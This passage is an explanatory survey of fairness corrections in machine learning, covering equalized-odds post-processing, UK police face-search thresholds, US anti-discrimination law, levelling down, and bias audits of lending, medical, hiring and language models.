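Equalized odds is harder to achieve because false positive rates must match as well as true positive rates. If the model predicts one group better than the other, there may be no pair of thresholds, one for each group, that gives both groups the same two rates, apart from approving everyone or no one. Hardt and colleagues solve this by randomizing some decisions.

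Suppose the lender's rule for group G, which is hard to predict, approves 70% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would default. Its rule for group H does better on both counts, with 77.5% and 15%. To match group G, the lender follows group H's rule with probability $q$. Otherwise it ignores the rule and approves the applicant with probability $c$:

$$77.5q + 100(1-q)c = 70, \qquad 15q + 100(1-q)c = 20.$$

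Subtracting the second equation from the first gives $62.5q = 50$, so $q = 0.8$, and then $c = 0.4$. The lender follows the rule 80% of the time and approves with a 40% chance the other 20% of the time. As a check, 0.8 × 77.5% + 0.2 × 40% = 70%, and 0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 40% = 20%.

An applicant from group H whom the rule would approve now has a 12% chance of refusal (0.2 × 0.6). One whom it would refuse has an 8% chance of a loan (0.2 × 0.4). In a group of 1,000, of whom 600 would repay, the expected results are:

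| Group H | Approved before | Lose a loan | Gain a loan | Approved after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay (600) | 465 | 56 | 11 | 420 |
| Would default (400) | 60 | 7 | 27 | 80 |

The lender makes 45 fewer good loans and 20 more bad ones. Creditworthy people in group H lose the most, and nobody in group G gains a loan.

A lender that has scores as well as yes-or-no decisions can use the lottery for fewer applicants. It sets two thresholds for group H, approves everyone above the upper one, refuses everyone below the lower one, and draws lots only for people in between. The strongest applicants then no longer risk being refused by chance. Equal opportunity requires matching only one rate, so one threshold per group is enough and no lottery is needed.

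Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in having the worst-predicted group limit the results for every group. A lender that had accepted poor predictions for group G now loses money in group H too, which gives it a reason to look for better data about group G. If it raised group G's rates to 77.5% and 15%, it could drop the lottery. The argument is reasonable for a lender that can obtain such data, but weaker for a court that can't. Until the lender's predictions for group G improve, it refuses 56 creditworthy people in group H for a reason unrelated to their finances.

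The method also requires each person's group to be known when a decision is made. *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (2019) notes that the original method assumes this and also assumes that the developer knows the true error rates instead of estimating them from a sample. For small groups, these estimates can be far off, and the developer may correct a gap that is mostly due to chance.

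### Two explanations that produce the same figures

Even with perfect data, error rates can't reveal why a score differs between groups. Hardt and colleagues show this with two invented situations.

Suppose a lender scores loan applicants in two different cases. In the first, it has a useful record of each applicant's financial behaviour, and it improves its predictions by adding points for belonging to the group that repays more often. In the second, it scores applicants only on wealth, which alone determines their chance of repayment, but one group is richer. Most people would object more to the first score, which judges applicants partly by their group.

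Hardt and colleagues chose the numbers so that scores, groups and outcomes have the same statistical relationship in both situations. An auditor who sees only those three things can't tell the situations apart. In both, the lender corrects the scores by subtracting the average advantage of the richer or more reliable group. This removes the points for group membership in the first situation, but in the second it gives different scores to two people with the same wealth, which Hardt and colleagues call "corrective discrimination". Whether to apply the correction therefore depends on knowing how the score came about, or on deciding that people who would repay deserve equal treatment whatever the reason for the gap.

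### A comparison of 11,000 models

Because post-processing is simple, many researchers assumed that more elaborate methods would beat it. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, tested this by training 11,000 models on six tabular datasets of 49,000 to 2.3 million records each. Five of the datasets came from US census surveys, with tasks such as predicting income or health insurance coverage. The main tests compared four racial groups.

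Cruz and Hardt found two faults in earlier comparisons of bias mitigation methods. Researchers usually made post-processing equalise error rates exactly, while other methods left some gap and so kept more accuracy. Researchers also compared methods that started from different models, so a method could look better at correcting bias merely because its underlying predictions were better.

Cruz and Hardt address the first fault with a version of post-processing that allows a chosen gap between groups. They address the second with "unprocessing", which takes a model that another method has already made fairer and resets its thresholds for each group to maximise accuracy, ignoring fairness. This shows how good the model's scores are.

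Suppose an ordinary model is right 82% of the time with a 20-point gap in error rates between groups, and a model trained for fairness is right 79% of the time with a 5-point gap. Neither is better on both measures, but if unprocessing raises the second model's accuracy to only 80%, its scores are worse than the ordinary model's. Setting group thresholds on the ordinary model to allow the same 5-point gap should then give more than 79% accuracy.

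For each of the five census datasets, Cruz and Hardt trained 1,000 models, 50 for each of 20 combinations of learning method and fairness method. The fairness methods included learned representations and the reductions method of Agarwal and colleagues. They chose the model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing, without regard to fairness, and post-processed it for a range of permitted gaps. On new data, the post-processed model matched or beat all 1,000 models at every gap. Among the other methods, those applied during training did best, while the pre-processing methods gave poor trade-offs. Learned representations could nearly close the gap, but only with a large loss of accuracy. The reductions method took about ten times as long to train as the ordinary model it was built on.

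An earlier theorem helps explain the result. Hardt and colleagues had proved that if a score gives each person's true chance of the outcome, given all the available features, then no equalized-odds method can beat post-processing that score. For an imperfect score, the extra loss is at most

$$2\sqrt{2}\; d,$$

where $d$ measures how far the score's error rates can stray from those of the ideal score, over all groups and thresholds. If the rates are never more than 1 percentage point apart and each mistake costs 1, post-processing adds at most about 3 mistakes per 100 people. Other researchers have constructed cases in which post-processing does badly, but Cruz and Hardt found none in their data. They suggest that modern methods for tables already produce scores close to ideal.

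The evidence is strong for tabular data, but the study did not test images or text. It also did not test every published method, because many have no usable software, and it compared methods only on equalized odds. Cruz and Hardt take no position on whether anyone should equalise error rates. Post-processing openly applies a different rule to each group, so a developer who may use people's group only in training has to choose another method, even if it is less accurate.

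### The threshold for police face searches

A single threshold can also affect groups differently, as UK police found with face recognition. The Police National Database contains about 19 million custody photographs. Police search it about 25,000 times a month, often with a CCTV image, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a test of the search software. The software, from Cognitec, returns the most similar photographs above a set threshold. A trained operator and an investigating officer then check the possible matches.

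The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the test. It used pictures of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 custody photographs, divided almost equally between Asian, Black and white men and women. In 3,513 searches, the volunteer had a photograph in the database. With no threshold, the correct photograph came first in 3,510 of these searches. In another 3,914 searches, the volunteer had no photograph in the database, so any match was false.

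The table shows the share of searches in the first set that found the right person, and the share in the second set that returned a false match.

| Threshold | False: white | False: Asian | False: Black | False: Black women | Correct: white | Correct: Asian | Correct: Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% | 99.7% | 100% | 99.8% |
| 0.80 | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% | 98.7% | 99.4% | 99.2% |
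| 0.85 | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 96.9% | 99.2% | 96.8% |
| 0.90 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 91.3% | 97.9% | 86.9% |

As in NIST's tests, false positives varied far more between groups than missed matches did, until the threshold became very strict. At a threshold of 0.8, the false positive rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. At 0.9, there were no false positives, but the software missed 13% of Black volunteers, 9% of white volunteers and 2% of Asian volunteers.

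The difference between groups at 0.8 is far too large to be due to chance, but the often-quoted ratio of 100 to 1 between Asian and white people is imprecise. The figure for white people probably rests on one false match in about 1,600 searches, so a second false match would have halved the ratio.

In this test, a threshold of 0.85 would have removed nearly all the false matches and still found about 97% of the people in the database. Separate thresholds by race would have improved little on that. Using 0.8 for white people and 0.85 for everyone else would have found 98.7% of white volunteers instead of 96.9%, but an officer would have had to classify every unknown face by race.

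A false match harms the person in the database, whom police may then investigate, while the person in the CCTV picture is unaffected. The National Physical Laboratory therefore also estimated who would appear in the results if the people searched for had the same demographic mix as the people police arrest. Based on its arrest figures, about 10% of the people searched for would be Black, 8% Asian and 82% white. At a threshold of 0.7, the top false match would be a Black person 25% of the time, an Asian person 31% and a white person 43%. Black women's share would be 9%, compared with 37% if police searched equally often for each group. The laboratory concludes that whom police search for can affect these shares more than the algorithm's bias does.

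### A higher threshold, ordered and withdrawn

Police chiefs first learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the Home Office published the test. According to internal documents cited in Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an investigation for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian, the National Police Chiefs' Council then ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The higher threshold also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the order the following month.

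It is unclear how much useful evidence the police lost. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from the lowest in the table to the highest removed only 8% of the correct matches. If real searches gave similar results, most of the lost leads were wrong. But the test pictures were generally good, and a blurred CCTV image may get a low score even when it shows the right person. A strict threshold could therefore have removed many correct matches too. The laboratory says that police may need to adjust the threshold for image quality.

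The real database is also about 100 times the size of the test database, which gives more chances of a false match at any threshold. The council would have needed a record of how many of the earlier matches were correct to tell useful leads from useless ones. Neither the council nor the Home Office would tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police were using in late 2025.

The data protection regulator had not heard of the problem either. The *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (Information Commissioner's Office, 5 December 2025) calls it "disappointing" that the regulator learned of the bias only a week earlier, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police.

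The Home Office relies on its manual checks. It says that possible matches are intelligence, not evidence, and that police have always had to look for corroboration. According to the internal documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025. This is weak reassurance, because the count depends on forces recognising and reporting their own mistakes and excludes people whom officers questioned but did not arrest.

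### A new algorithm and the same choice

The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm from IDEMIA. Another Home Office *Summary* (2025) reports that the National Physical Laboratory found settings at which the new algorithm is accurate and shows no significant differences between groups. Better software can therefore avoid much of the conflict that police faced with the old algorithm. But the police could still choose other settings, since the Home Office treats later changes as operational policy.

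In a letter of 19 March, the chair of Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights asked the Home Secretary whether police outside a pilot were still using the old algorithm, and whether they would have to keep the new one at the unbiased settings (*Facial Recognition Technology*, 2026). The chair also mentioned allegations that face recognition had led to wrongful arrests of men from ethnic minorities, including one after the test was published. Six days later, the policing minister, Sarah Jones, told Parliament that an inspection would look for wrongful arrests (*Police*, 2026).

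The police inspectorate published its findings in November 2026. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by a company that sells face-comparison software, summarises them. Police made 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match. In some cases officers relied on a possible match without enough other checks. Police did not always record their use of the software, and forces had kept custody photographs they should have deleted. The inspectors also found that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

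These findings weaken the case for leaving the threshold low and trusting officers to catch the errors. A lower threshold sends officers more false matches, disproportionately of Black and Asian people, who are therefore more exposed to harm when officers fail to check properly. Poor records also make it hard to find out how often this happens. On 4 November, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced new laws on police face recognition, including an independent watchdog. A watchdog could require forces to report their threshold and how many leads proved correct, so that someone outside the police could judge the trade-off.

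### What US law allows

American employers have much less freedom to correct decisions by group. The Civil Rights Act of 1991, which also restricts repairing test scores, forbids different cutoffs on employment-related tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. If a hiring model's score counts as such a test, the law rules out both separate thresholds and the lottery. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act similarly forbids lenders to treat applicants differently by race or sex. Outside mortgages, lenders generally may not ask about an applicant's race.

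Courts have been more tolerant of group-specific rules that make predictions more accurate. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court accepted the use of sex in COMPAS partly because it improved accuracy. That reasoning supports separate scales for men and women that reflect real differences in reoffending, but not separate thresholds meant to equalise error rates. The constitutional limits on using race are also much stricter than those on using sex.

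The legality of a correction can also depend on when it is made. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven had discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because too few Black candidates would have qualified. The Supreme Court ruled that this was unlawful discrimination, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would otherwise have been liable for the exam's unequal effects. But the court left employers free to consider, before a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair chance. An employer therefore probably faces less legal risk if it compares several models before use, picks one with a smaller gap between groups and applies the same rule to every applicant than if it changes results after seeing who passed.

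The federal government has reduced the pressure to correct unintended gaps. An executive order of April 2025 directed agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules, and in June 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion attacking the EEOC guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. Workers can still sue under Title VII, so private lawsuits now matter more.

The most prominent case is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in 2023 after applying for more than 100 jobs through its software and getting none of them. In July 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact claims proceed, on the theory that a vendor that screens applicants can be liable as the employers' agent. In May 2025 the judge let the age claim proceed as a nationwide collective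 action, which other applicants aged 40 or over can join. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates.

A vendor also has the most room to correct its scores in response to the age claim. The 1991 Act's ban on separate cutoffs does not mention age, and in *General Dynamics v. Cline* (2004) the Supreme Court held that the federal age discrimination law does not stop employers from favouring older workers over younger ones. A vendor that found its scores too low for applicants over 40 could therefore consider a lower threshold for them. If the same software scored Black applicants too low, the vendor would have to look for a better model that applies one rule to everyone.

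## Whether corrections help the people they are meant for

A correction can close the measured gap between two groups without making the disadvantaged group better off. Most fairness criteria require only that groups get equal results, however good or bad those results are.

### Equality at a lower level

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that many fairness methods level down, as when a lender closes a gap in refusals by refusing more good borrowers in the favoured group. Their example is a model that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases in Black patients than in white patients. In the invented figures below, 500 patients in each group will develop cancer, and a clinic scans everyone whose predicted risk is at least 50%. "Extra mistakes" counts both missed cancers and unnecessary scans.

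| Decision rule | Cancers found, white patients | Cancers found, Black patients | Extra mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Original threshold | 400 of 500 | 300 of 500 | 0 |
| 2. Also scan 100 Black patients at 45% risk | 400 of 500 | 345 of 500 | 10 |
| 3. Rule 2, but stop scanning 100 white patients at 55% risk | 345 of 500 | 345 of 500 | 20 |
| 4. Rule 2, and scan 220 more Black patients at 25% risk | 400 of 500 | 400 of 500 | 120 |

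Rules 3 and 4 both satisfy equal opportunity. A method that maximises accuracy under that constraint picks rule 3, because it adds far fewer mistakes than rule 4. Rule 3 misses 55 more cancers in white patients than rule 2 and finds no more in Black patients. Rule 4 finds 55 more cancers in Black patients than rule 2 but adds 165 unnecessary scans.

Mittelstadt and colleagues explain that reversing the model's least certain decisions reduces accuracy the least, and both groups have some of these decisions. The choice of rule 3 also depends on treating a missed cancer and an unnecessary scan as equally bad. If a missed cancer counted ten times as much, rule 4 would have the lowest weighted error total of the four, even without a fairness constraint.

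Mittelstadt and colleagues ran example code from two popular fairness toolkits. Both the reductions method on the Adult income data and reweighing on German credit data narrowed gaps between groups by raising one group's rate and lowering the other's. They also cite research on image models in which most methods equalised false negative rates by finding fewer positive cases in every group. Developers usually report only the gap, so they would not notice that a method had lowered one group's rate or missed more positive cases.

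Lower results for one group are sometimes unavoidable. If an employer has ten jobs to fill, hiring more women means hiring fewer men. Mittelstadt and colleagues object only to losses that don't help the disadvantaged group. They would still use fairness measures to detect disparities, but would set a minimum standard for every group instead of requiring equality. If the clinic required its model to find at least 80% of cancers in each group, only rule 4 would pass.

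### How often image models improve without harm

Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, measured how often corrections avoid this problem. They used seven image datasets, four of people, two of skin lesions and one of birds. On each dataset, they compared 13 correction methods with a carefully tuned ordinary model. One method could not handle one dataset, which left 90 results. They measured accuracy on all but the skin lesion datasets, where they measured how well the model ranked malignant cases above benign ones.

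| Result on new images | Number of results |
|---|---|
| Neither group worse off | 29 |
| Worse-served group gains, better-served group loses | 9 |
| Both groups worse off | 39 |
| Better-served group gains, worse-served group loses | 13 |

In 52 of the 90 results, the correction left the group that most needed help worse off than the ordinary model did. Some of these losses are a fraction of a percentage point and may be due to chance. The comparison is also stricter than in many earlier studies, where a poorly tuned ordinary model made corrections look better.

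RandAugment, which randomly alters the training images and was not designed to reduce bias, was the only method that harmed no group on any dataset. It narrowed the accuracy gap on only two of the seven datasets. On FairFace, a collection of face photographs, it widened the gap between men and women from 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points but raised accuracy for the worse-served sex from 66.3% to 67.7%. A method that penalises gaps during training narrowed the gap on CelebA photographs from 6.8 to 5.9 points, but accuracy for the worse-served sex fell from 83.8% to 83.2%. A developer who looked only at the gap would therefore have rejected RandAugment on FairFace and kept the penalty on CelebA.

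Checking a correction on the developer's own validation images did not reliably prevent harm. One method, which retrains only the model's last layer, appeared harmless on all seven datasets in validation but was harmless on only two when tested on new images.

The benchmark also covered vision-language models, which answer written questions about images and learn from far larger and more varied data. Larger versions were usually more accurate but not consistently fairer. As the LLaVA model grew from 7 billion to 34 billion parameters, its average accuracy rose from 68% to 71% and its average gap rose from 3.9 to 7.3 points. Google's Gemma 3 had a smaller gap on CelebA than the ordinary image model (4.5 points against 6.8), but it was correct for only 72% of the worse-served group, compared with 84% for the ordinary model.

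### Seventeen methods compared

Results for tables of personal records are similarly mixed. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*, tested 17 methods from all three families on five datasets, covering income, reoffending, credit, bank marketing and medical care. They applied each method to seven kinds of model, for a total of 938 combinations, and repeated each combination 50 times.

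Fairness improved significantly in 46% of cases, averaged over four measures. The gap in selection rates narrowed in 59% of cases, but the gap in overall error rates in only 24%. Performance fell significantly in 53% of cases, averaged over 11 measures. Both fairness and performance got worse in a quarter of cases. The most successful method came first in only 30% of comparisons.

Reweighing and learned representations both change the data before training, but their effects on performance differed greatly. Reweighing preserved performance best of all 17 methods, while learned representations caused a large drop in 89% of comparisons. Hardt and colleagues' equalized-odds correction, which changes decisions after training, was among the methods that reduced performance most often.

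That seems to contradict the success of post-processing on census data, but the 17-method study required post-processing to equalise error rates completely, a handicap that Cruz and Hardt removed. Cruz and Hardt also used larger datasets, which make thresholds for each group easier to estimate. Learned representations did badly in both studies, so the evidence against them is stronger than the evidence for any one alternative.

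A fall in measured accuracy is not always a loss, because the test labels may be biased too.

### One threshold method in eight settings

The initial gap in selection rates between the most and least selected groups may help predict whether a correction will work. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) tested a tool that gives each group its own threshold. The eight evaluations covered fields including criminal justice, lending, health care and education, and each used two or three models. The table counts models by the size of their initial gap.

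| Initial gap | Gap narrowed | Gap widened |
|---|---|---|
| Above 20 points | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 |
| 5 to 20 points | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Below 5 points | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

These counts are too small to establish a rule. Five of the 14 models with large gaps use the same law-school data, and counting those data once leaves six successes out of 11 or seven out of 12. The four models with small gaps use only two datasets, and their largest increase was from 0.9 to 3.1 points.

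Narla's own checks explain why the method failed to narrow some large gaps. Four of these failures came from datasets with tiny groups. The test data for COMPAS, for example, included only one Native American defendant, so that group's selection rate could only be 0% or 100%. When Narla ignored groups with fewer than 30 test records, the gap narrowed in 13 of 14 cases. The remaining failure disappeared when Narla chose the thresholds using records that the model had not learned from. The checks suggest that the method often works when a gap is large and well measured, but doubts remain about using it on small gaps.

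A correction that makes predictions nearly equal across income groups could still hurt poor borrowers. In data from the lender Lending Club, one model before correction predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. After correction the ratio was 0.97, but the share of borrowers predicted to default rose from under 4% to about 40% in every income group, twice the actual default rate. A lender that refused everyone the model flagged would treat rich and poor almost equally, but would turn away far more of both. Part of the increase came from a change in how the tool weighs mistakes, which Narla did not test separately from the fairness constraint.

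### Fairness at one hospital and the next

A correction that works at one hospital may fail at another. For *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston, varying the disease, the protected attribute and the correction method. With ordinary training, the false negative rate for enlarged hearts differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. Two of the correction methods, group DRO and adversarial training, could close that gap with little loss of overall performance.

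The researchers then tested the models on X-rays from other places, including California, Spain and Vietnam. Models that performed well overall in Boston usually did so elsewhere, but fairness was much less predictable. For fluid around the lungs, the models with the smallest gaps between age groups in Boston also had the smallest gaps elsewhere (a correlation of 0.98). For collapsed lungs, the models that were fairest in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere when patients were grouped by sex and race (a correlation of −0.50). Of the 16 combinations of disease and attribute, five had a negative correlation and three had a weak positive one.

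Suppose a model underestimates older patients' risk by 10 points because of how one hospital takes their X-rays, and a correction adds those points back. At a hospital that takes X-rays differently, the model may not make this error, and the correction would then cause it to overestimate older patients' risk by 10 points.

Models whose internal features contained less information about age, sex and race were often fairer at the new sites, so developers can use this measure to choose between models before they have data from elsewhere. In Boston, when the task was to identify healthy X-rays, models with more equal error rates between groups tended to have larger differences in calibration, which is the conflict that the fairness theorems describe.

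Later results are mixed. *FairEnc* (2026) describes a glaucoma model that improved both fairness and accuracy on one dataset but had to trade one for the other on a second. *FairGen* (2026), which creates synthetic medical images for training, reports trade-offs between fairness measures on three outside datasets. *FAST-CAD* (2025) is more encouraging. It reports that a stroke-diagnosis system combining adversarial training with group DRO stayed fair on 860 people recorded at home with consumer cameras, although its overall performance fell.

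Training on more varied data has not removed the problem either. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* compared a large chest X-ray model with radiologists on five international datasets. The gaps between demographic groups were consistently larger for the model, which missed disease more often in women, younger patients and Black patients.

Few medical studies check any of this. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviewed 78 studies of software that recognises standard views in pregnancy scans. Only 27 tested the software at a hospital that had supplied no training data, and only 11 compared results between groups of mothers. None tested a bias correction in a study planned in advance.

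### Loans that raise or lower credit scores

Even a correction that works as intended can do harm later. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, study what happens to borrowers after a lender equalises approval rates. In their simulation, a borrower's credit score rises by 75 points after repayment and falls by 150 after a default. For someone whose chance of repaying is $p$, the expected change is

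$$75p - 150(1-p) = 225p - 150.$$

A loan therefore raises the expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. If the bank loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, it makes money only when that chance is above 80%. On average, loans to people whose chance of repayment is between two-thirds and 80% help the borrower but lose the bank money.

Suppose a disadvantaged group has 1,000 members. The bank lends to the safest borrowers first, and the table shows what happens as it lends to more of the group.

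| Share of group given a loan | Repayment chance of the last 200 borrowers | Change in the group's average score |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | +10.5 |
| 40% | 75% | +14.25 |
| 60% | 60% | +11.25 |
| 80% | 40% | −0.75 |

Without demographic parity, this bank would lend to 20% of the group. If the rule raises the share to 40%, the group's average score rises more than it would have otherwise. If it raises the share to 80%, the average score falls, because the last 200 borrowers lose an average of 60 points each. Harm is more likely when the disadvantaged group is small, because the bank then loses less money by making bad loans to that group than by refusing good borrowers in the larger one.

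Liu and colleagues ran the simulation on about 300,000 US credit scores from 2003. When a default cost the bank four times its profit on a good loan, demographic parity lowered Black borrowers' average score. When a default cost ten times the profit, the bank lent more cautiously and the average did not fall. Equal opportunity did not lower the average in either case, but the researchers prove that it can in other populations.

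The simulation follows borrowers through only one round of lending, assumes that a refusal does no harm, and measures wellbeing by credit score alone. It also assumes that the bank knows each person's chance of repaying. Liu and colleagues show that if the bank underestimates a disadvantaged group's chance of repaying, as can happen with label bias, fairness rules are more likely to help because the bank was already lending the group too little.

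Their alternative is to maximise the group's expected gain while limiting the bank's loss of profit. In the table, that would mean lending to 40% if the bank could afford it. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) turns a similar idea into a training method that limits the probability of choosing a model with unfair long-term effects. Both approaches require knowing how decisions affect people later.

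### A hiring process with equal totals

A fair model may also be part of an unfair process. Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency, uses software from the vendor TalentClue to find candidates for employers. Staff choose the search terms, review the results and draw up a shortlist. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited the whole process using about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairings recorded between September 2017 and September 2022.

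Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference small enough to be due to chance. As with the pymetrics hiring models, breaking the figures down revealed gaps that an auditor comparing only the totals would have missed.

| Shortlisting rate | Women | Men | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-time jobs | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time jobs | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |
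| Jobs paying €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Jobs paying over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |

The agency also shortlisted 10.4% of women aged 46 to 55, compared with 13.3% of men that age. In 15 of 20 sectors, it matched women to vacancies with lower pay than men's. The records included nobody aged 55 or over, although that age group makes up 15.6% of Barcelona's workforce.

A more detailed test of the shortlists would have shown the gaps between men and women. But comparing selection rates can't show that older candidates were missing, because the agency had none to select or reject. Galdón-Clavell found that they were missing by comparing the records with the city's workforce, and notes that missing data might be the cause. Testing only the software would also have missed the effect of the staff's search terms and shortlisting choices, which the agency did not record.

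The audit can't establish what caused any of the gaps. It had no data on qualifications or experience, 24% of records lacked the candidate's gender, and TalentClue did not disclose how its search works. The audit therefore can't show whether correcting the search algorithm would have helped women.

The result of an audit also depended on when it was done. The gap in shortlisting rates between men and women fell from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, with no recorded attempt to reduce it. Over the same period, the overall shortlisting rate fell from about 18% to 9%. If the gap had only shrunk in proportion to the overall rate, it would still have been about 3 points, so something else must have changed too.

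### Choosing a measure and watching it in use

Defenders of bias correction can reply that many of these failures come from targeting the wrong measure or checking it only once. After the *Gender Shades* audit, companies reduced their errors on darker-skinned women without making more errors on lighter-skinned men. The auditors had reported error rates for each group, so nobody could have presented worse results for one group as progress for another.

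Two medical studies support this reply. *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* corrected models for combinations of race, ethnicity and sex. In one set of hospital records, false negative rates within those groups fell by 11.3%, with no loss in how well the model ranked patients overall. In a second set they fell by 6.3%, with some loss of precision.

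*What makes clinical machine learning fair?* describes a model that missed too many events in neurological patients. Recalibrating its scores and training separate models did not help. The researchers suspected label bias, because the definition of an event used the same blood-pressure limit for everyone. When they raised the limit for neurological patients, the model caught 63% of events in that group, up from 48%, while results for respiratory patients got slightly worse. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the new limit changes which events count.

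Monitoring can show whether such gains last. Narla tested a monitor that adds up how far the gap in selection rates exceeds a limit at each check:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + \text{gap}_t - 0.11).$$

The monitor raises an alert when $S_t$ passes 0.10. A steady gap of 14 points adds 0.03 at each check, so it triggers an alert at the fourth. Of 21 corrected models, the monitor flagged nine almost immediately because the correction had never narrowed their gap enough. It flagged another five after Narla simulated a gradual return towards the original gap. No one has yet shown that the monitor works on real changes over time.

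Such a monitor also has the weaknesses of the gap it tracks. It raised no alert for the corrected Lending Club models, although one of them predicted default for 40% of borrowers. A lender would need to track each group's approval and default rates as well as the difference between them. A hospital would need to measure each group's rate of missed disease among its own patients. In an early version of their X-ray study, *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023), Yang and colleagues suggest that monitoring models in use may be more valuable than guarantees made beforehand.

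Barcelona Activa could not yet do this properly. It would first have to record which search terms and filters its staff use, and find out from employers whom they hired.

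## Whether the methods work on language models

Most of the corrections described so far rely on a table of people that lists each person's group and a recorded outcome. Large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, are not trained on such a table. Developers first train a model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web, which produces a base model. In post-training, they use example answers and people's judgments of which answers are better to turn the base model into an assistant that follows instructions.

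An older hiring model predicts one outcome, such as a supervisor's rating, and the employer chooses a threshold. An employer who asks a chatbot to score a résumé from 1 to 100 has no record of the correct score, which is needed to test for equal opportunity or equalized odds. Researchers therefore usually change the applicant's name, or another clue to the person's group, and check whether the answer changes. This shows whether the clue affects the answer, but not whether the model makes more mistakes about one group of real applicants.

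A language model used in hiring may also draft letters, translate and explain the law. A correction meant for hiring can change its answers to unrelated questions, a risk that doesn't arise with a lender's model that only predicts repayment.

### Where developers can intervene

For a language model, pre-processing means filtering or balancing the training text. Reweighing is hard to apply, because its formula uses the share of records with each combination of group and outcome. A web page can be about Black Americans, by a Black American or in African American English, and each way of defining the group would give a different count. Developers can instead remove abusive pages, or add copies of sentences with "he" and "she" swapped. But filtering can worsen underrepresentation, as it does for African American English.

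In-processing happens mainly in post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on example answers. In preference training, raters compare two answers to the same request, and a second model learns a score $r$ that predicts their choices:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

If answer A scores one point higher than answer B, raters are expected to prefer it about 73% of the time. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. This can work well against insults, which a rater can see in a single answer. But if a model gives men's and women's résumés average scores that differ by two points, the gap appears only when someone compares many answers, so raters cannot penalise it. The training formula has no term for a gap between groups, although a developer could add one.

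The closest equivalents of post-processing leave the model unchanged. They include instructions such as "ignore race and sex", automatic checks of the output, and human review. An employer that rents a model from a vendor can usually use only these methods.

### Résumé tests that disagree

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested an early way of using language models to screen résumés. Three open models turned each résumé and job description into a list of numbers, then ranked the résumés by how similar their lists were to the job's. The study tested 3 million combinations of job, race and sex, according to GeekWire's *AI overwhelmingly prefers white and male job candidates*. The University of Washington reports that the models favored white-sounding names in 85% of tests and women's names in only 11%,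 and never favored Black men's names over white men's.

Those percentages are shares of statistical tests, so they don't measure how large the preference was. Suppose a model selects 51% of white applicants and 49% of Black applicants for every job. With 100,000 résumés from each group, every test would be significant, and white names would be favoured "100% of the time".

Tests of chatbot-style models often find the opposite preference. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues had models assess applications for teaching jobs after changing only names and pronouns. Wharton's *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models* reports that the models rated women and people of colour above white men. The researchers compared altered versions of the same application because the impact ratio was too imprecise to show whether the models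 preferred one group.

In 2025 An, Huang and colleagues asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned identities (summarised in VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases*, 2025). Women scored higher than men with similar qualifications, but Black men scored lower than white men. The differences could change the chance of being hired by about 1 to 3 percentage points. An auditor who tested only for sex would have missed the penalty for Black men.

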